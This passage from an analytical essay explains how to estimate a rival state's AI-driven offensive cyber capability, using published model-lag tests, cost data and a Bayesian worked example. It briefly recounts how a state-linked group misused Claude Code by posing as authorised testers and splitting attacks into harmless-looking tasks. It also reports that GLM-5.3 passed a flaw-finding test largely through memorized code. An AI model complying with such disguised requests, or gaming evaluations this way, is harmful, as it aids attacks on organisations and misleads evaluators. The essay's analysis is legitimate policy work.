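4. Collect evidence from its operations. Ask how probable each piece would be if the rival were weak, and how probable if it were strong.
5. Give a range of success rates and the probability that the true rate lies inside it.
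6. Name the facts that would change the range most, and set a date for repeating the estimate.

The floor may account for most of a small criminal group's capability, but the third step usually adds the most uncertainty when the rival is a state with its own AI industry.

### The floor

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can't monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. Any rival that can rent a few chips can therefore use at least that model and, with some effort, remove its safeguards.

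In July 2026, the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* AISI gave open and closed models the same tests, matched each open model to the closed model with the most similar results, and counted the months between their releases. From internal tests, AISI had estimated a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

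GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), did about as well on 70 tasks from the narrow suite as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. Each model had five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. On the same tasks, DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best cyber models even when new. V4-Pro's lag on that range is therefore longer than the headline figure.

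AISI regards the range results as weaker evidence because it has few ranges. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked security skill or because it lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to maximize the open models' performance, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

The open models were also cheaper. At list prices, a run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts help only if V4-Pro has some chance of succeeding.

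A lag in months is hard to convert into a lag in ability. GPT-6 Astra could solve Zero Energy, but GPT-5.6 Sol, only a few months older, could not. When closed models improve that fast, a rival four months behind may be unable to complete a task that the leader completes every time.

In December 2026 the National Cyber Security Centre's Peter Haigh forecast that open models with cyber abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's would "likely become available" during 2027. Help Net Security quotes him as basing this on a lag of four to six months, slightly shorter than AISI's published range. OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026, so a lag of four to seven months would mean comparable open models arrive between January and April 2027, and a lag of ten months would mean July. If Haigh used "likely" as British intelligence assessments do, he meant a probability of roughly 55% to 75%, which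 leaves a considerable chance that the forecast is wrong.

The NCSC used the same kind of graded language in an earlier assessment. It said it was "highly likely" (normally 80% to 90%) that AI would make skilled groups better at finding and using zero-days if they could adapt or build their own models. Such wording at least lets readers check later whether the forecaster was overconfident.

### American tests of Chinese models

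The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests Chinese models. In November 2025 it tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. CAISI reports that the model scored 40.0% on Cybench, compared with 73.5% for GPT-5 and 49.5% for gpt-oss, an open-weight OpenAI model. On CVE-Bench, another cyber benchmark, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 50.5% and GPT-5 scored 65.6%.

CAISI estimated an overall lag of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was tested in April 2026. CAISI uses the Elo formula with tasks in place of opponents, so each model gets a rating for ability and each task gets one for difficulty. The ratings are 800 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. On a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time, these ratings imply a success rate of 76% for Opus 4.6 and 93% for GPT-5.5.

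The eight months are a poor measure of cyber ability, because security was only one of five equally weighted subjects, alongside mathematics, science, abstract reasoning and software engineering. The security part used one set of 285 puzzles, on which GPT-5.5 scored 71%, Opus 4.6 46% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 32%. CAISI ran DeepSeek's model on only some of the puzzles and used the formula to estimate its score on all of them. That estimate can be wrong if the model is unusually strong or weak at some type of puzzle, because the formula represents ability as a single number. CAISI also used one basic scaffold and a budget of a million weighted tokens per puzzle, so the scores are lower bounds.

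CAISI works for a government that wants American models to lead, which is a reason to treat its findings with caution. But it chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its setup. DeepSeek chose which benchmark results to publish, and on those benchmarks its model looked about level with American models released two months earlier.

CAISI and AISI also agree where their tests overlap most. CAISI found GLM-5.2's cyber ability similar to Opus 4.6's, as AISI had on its short tasks.

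The two institutes then jointly tested Moonshot's next large model, Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. K3 never gained full control of the program in 41 tasks, while the strongest models did so in 20 on average. On The Last Ones, K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 28.5 for the best American models, and finished once in ten attempts. K3's overall cyber rating comes from ExploitBench alone, because the way the model was hosted limited which tests the institutes could run. The cap of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones would also hurt K3 more than its rivals if K3 writes more text to solve the same problem.

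Estimates differed most for Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which followed in August. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports the American estimate that the model lags by around four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the lag at six to seven months on Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks.

| Open model | Tester and test | Lag behind the best closed models |
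|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, five subjects | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, The Last Ones | Almost 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, cyber tests | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | CAISI, cyber tests | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Barry, cyber index | 6 to 7 months |

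GLM-5.3 looks strongest at building exploits and weaker at complete attacks. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it can build complete exploits on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview can. According to The Straits Times, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12% of attempts in their tests and Mythos in 14%. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and argues for restricted release, but their finding that a free rival nearly equals Anthropic's own product is unlikely to help Anthropic sell it.

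Irregular found a bigger gap between GLM-5.3 and GPT-6 Astra on multi-stage attacks. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment with a somewhat different test.

Some of GLM-5.3's apparent skill also comes from memorized code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports on a test in which Irregular added flaws to open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorized the original code can spot what has changed, but this would not help it find an unnoticed flaw in the original. Irregular has seen closed models do the same, so the effect on the lag is unclear.

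A rival's scaffold may matter more than any of these gaps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a comparison by the Israeli firm A Security, which ran seven models inside its own system of four agents. The targets were newly built web applications, each with 14 planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any closed model in the test, including GPT-5.6 Sol. It cost $0.81 per confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. The test has limits, since the firm sells such a system, the flaws were planted, and the costs leave out parts of a full scan. Still, an outsider who had seen only DeepSeek's lag on general tests would probably have expected it to do worse than the closed models.

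### What a rival can add to the floor

A published model can be weaker than the one its developer uses. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, so during that time Z.ai had a model that outsiders couldn't download.

The gap may be growing. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the offensive abilities of recent models before releasing them, and that Alibaba withheld the weights of its latest flagship. China's commerce ministry has proposed banning the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks. If the ban takes effect, open models could fall further behind while the models available to the Chinese state keep improving. Haigh's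 forecast for 2027 could then hold for the state but not for criminals who depend on free models.

Access to other companies' models also affects what a rival can build. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on a stronger model's answers, gaining some of its ability with much less computing. Investigators for the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of such extraction. Both accusations come from the US government, which is a party to the rivalry, and the companies' overall dependence on distillation is hard to measure. If the claim is largely right, a count of Chinese chips understates what Chinese developers can reach while they have access to American models, and may overstate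 how fast they could progress without it.

### Evidence from operations

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it called GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the group to the Chinese state with high confidence. The attackers claimed to be a security firm doing authorised tests and split the work into small tasks that looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. A few of the attacks succeeded. Claude sometimes gave the attackers passwords that didn't work, which slowed them down.

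GTG-1002 attacked with Claude, which ran on somebody else's chips, so an estimate based on the group's own hardware would have missed the campaign. The campaign is good evidence that the group could direct an agent against many targets at once, but it is little evidence of how capable China's own models are. The group may have chosen Claude because the Chinese models were worse, or because it didn't want to expose better tools. Anthropic, which reported the campaign, published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check its account.

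Anthropic could describe the campaign in detail because it had the attackers' requests in its logs. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* compares such logs with five other sources of evidence and argues that several may disappear.

| Source | What it can reveal | Why it is partial or may become scarcer |
|---|---|---|
| Logs kept by model providers | Exactly what an attacker asked a model to do | Attackers can run open models themselves or split the work among providers |
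| Investigations after attacks | Malicious code that calls a model, or activity too fast for a person | Attackers can hide or fake these signs, and most victims keep the findings private |
| Criminal forums | Which tools criminals buy and what they think of them | Skilled groups rarely talk there, and others may move to private channels |
| Published attack tools | What anyone can do with them | The best tools stay private, and authors may stop publishing |
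| Defenders' own use of AI | Whether models can find flaws in real software | Companies publish what suits them |
| Capability tests | Success rates under known conditions | Models outgrow the tests, and some testers don't publish |

Attackers have more and more reason to leave rented models as open ones improve and providers tighten their safeguards. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that models at GLM-5.2's level could let criminals manage teams of hacking agents in private. Some attackers already use open-weight models. Ding and Anderson report that the security firm CrowdStrike found hackers using DeepSeek's model in attacks on organisations in 14 countries.

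A lack of reported attacks is weak evidence that a rival lacks cyber capability. The US Department of Justice has found that victims report only 15% of cybercrime to law enforcement. If investigators recognise the use of AI in one in five of the reported cases, each AI-assisted attack has a 3% chance of being recorded as AI-assisted. A group could then carry out 20 such attacks with a 54% chance that none would be recorded that way (0.97²⁰). The attacks that are discovered also tend to be the careless ones.

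Investigators occasionally get much better evidence. The security firm Gambit Security accessed an attacker's private servers and recovered the instructions and permissions that the attacker had given Claude Code. Such evidence reveals the scaffold as well as the model, although the attacker may keep a stronger agent for more valuable targets.

### Rankings of national cyber power

Two well-known rankings compare whole countries. Harvard's Belfer Center covered 30 of them in its *National Cyber Power Index 2022*. It scores each country on eight objectives, including domestic surveillance, defence, foreign intelligence, destroying an opponent's infrastructure, and influence over international rules. For each objective it multiplies a score for intent by a score for capability, then averages the results:

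power = (1/8) × Σ (intent × capability)

A country with high capability and little intent can therefore rank below a weaker but more determined one. With scores from 0 to 1, a capability of 0.9 and an intent of 0.3 multiply to 0.27, while 0.5 and 0.8 multiply to 0.40. This makes sense for predicting who will act but would mislead someone who wants to know who would win. Destroying infrastructure also counts for only an eighth of the total. The capability scores rely on public data such as laws, staffing and the size of the technology industry, so they mostly measure resources. The United States came first, followed by China, Russia and the United Kingdom.

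The International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, used expert judgement instead of a formula. Its *Cyber Capabilities and National Power* (2021) assessed 15 countries in seven categories, from strategy and intelligence to resilience and offensive capability, and sorted them into three tiers. It gave great weight to a country's digital industry and put the United States alone in the first tier. China, Russia and the United Kingdom were in the second tier, and North Korea was in the third. In 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, one of the largest thefts ever recorded. The third tier may still be right for North Korea as a whole, because its own networks and industry are weak, but it would be a poor measure of the threat the country poses to a cryptocurrency exchange.

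AI weakens the link between these resources and results. The number of trained operators is a weaker measure of a country's capacity when an agent can do most of an operator's work, and a domestic technology industry matters less to a country that can rent or download a model. The rankings also go out of date faster. If the length of task that agents can finish doubles every six months, it grows 16-fold in the two years between the Belfer Center's 2020 and 2022 editions. A useful update would record which models each country's agencies can use without safeguards and how quickly its companies install patches. The older rankings remain useful as background on institutions and intent.

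### Two rivals with equal chips

Corland and Vessia are fictional states with 20,000 AI chips each. An analyst wants to know how often each could take over a network like Zero Energy on a given date. Each attempt starts from a foothold inside the network, nobody responds to the attack, and the attacker can use up to 48 hours and $1,000.

The analyst considers three levels of capability. At the first, the public level, the state has only the best open model in an ordinary scaffold and succeeds in 0% to 5% of attempts, a guess based on GPT-5.6 Sol's failures. At the second, it has an agent improved by further training or a better scaffold and succeeds in 10% to 50%. At the third, it has an agent equal to GPT-6 Astra and succeeds in 75% to 100%. Because the two states have equal chips, the analyst starts by giving each level the same probability for one state as for the other.

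The analyst has one clue about each country. Corland's leading developer, which works with the country's army, has refused to publish its newest model because of the model's cyber abilities. The analyst puts the probability of such a refusal at 20% if Corland is at the public level, 40% if it has an improved agent and 60% if it has an Astra-level one. Investigators have found that Vessia's recent attacks used a public model in an ordinary scaffold. The analyst puts the probability of that at 70%, 20% and 10% for the same three levels, allowing for the chance that a strong state might still use a weaker agent for routine work.

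Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the probability of the clue in that case, then divides each product by the total. For Corland, the products are 0.60 × 0.2 = 0.12, 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.10 and 0.15 × 0.6 = 0.09, which add up to 0.31.

| Level | Success rate | Starting probability | Corland | Vessia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 0–5% | 60% | 39% | 87% |
| Improved | 10–50% | 25% | 32% | 10% |
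| Astra-level | 75–100% | 15% | 29% | 3% |

The analyst can now be 87% confident that Vessia succeeds in at most 5% of attempts, and 97% confident that it succeeds in at most half. For Corland, the analyst can be only 71% confident that it succeeds in at most half, and would need better evidence to narrow the range.

These figures depend on the analyst's guesses. If the analyst assumes that an Astra-level Corland would withhold its model 30% of the time instead of 60%, the probability that Corland is at that level falls from 29% to 17%.

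The analyst can repeat the calculation for several possible discoveries to find out which would matter most. The table uses typical success rates of 2%, 30% and 90% for the three levels and gives the average over all three. It assumes that investigators who capture an agent can run it as well as its owner does, and that its runs are independent.

| New fact | Corland's average success rate | Vessia's average success rate |
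|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 8% |
| The state has twice as many chips as thought | 42% | 9% |
| A credible report that it has Astra without safeguards | 82% | 53% |
| A captured copy of its best agent succeeds in 3 of 3 runs | 88% | 83% |
| The captured copy fails in 3 of 3 runs | 9% | 3% |

The analyst assumed that such a discovery about chips would be 1.5 times as probable for an Astra-level state as for one at the public level. The analyst used a ratio of 50 for the report, because false reports of that kind are rare. Doubling the chips therefore barely changes either estimate, while a successful test of a captured agent changes both the most.

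If investigators could capture only one agent, they should choose Corland's. On the current probabilities, Vessia's agent has only about a 3% chance of succeeding in all three runs, so testing it would probably confirm what the analyst already believes. Corland's has about a 22% chance of succeeding in all three and about a 48% chance of failing in all three, and either result would settle much of the question.

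Neither estimate covers defence. To judge how the two states would fare against each other, the analyst would also need to estimate how well each protects its own networks. One of the few clues visible from outside is how long each state takes to patch its internet-facing machines.

The estimates also need an early expiry date. If someone publishes the weights of an Astra-level model in 2027, both states could reach the top level within weeks without buying any chips.
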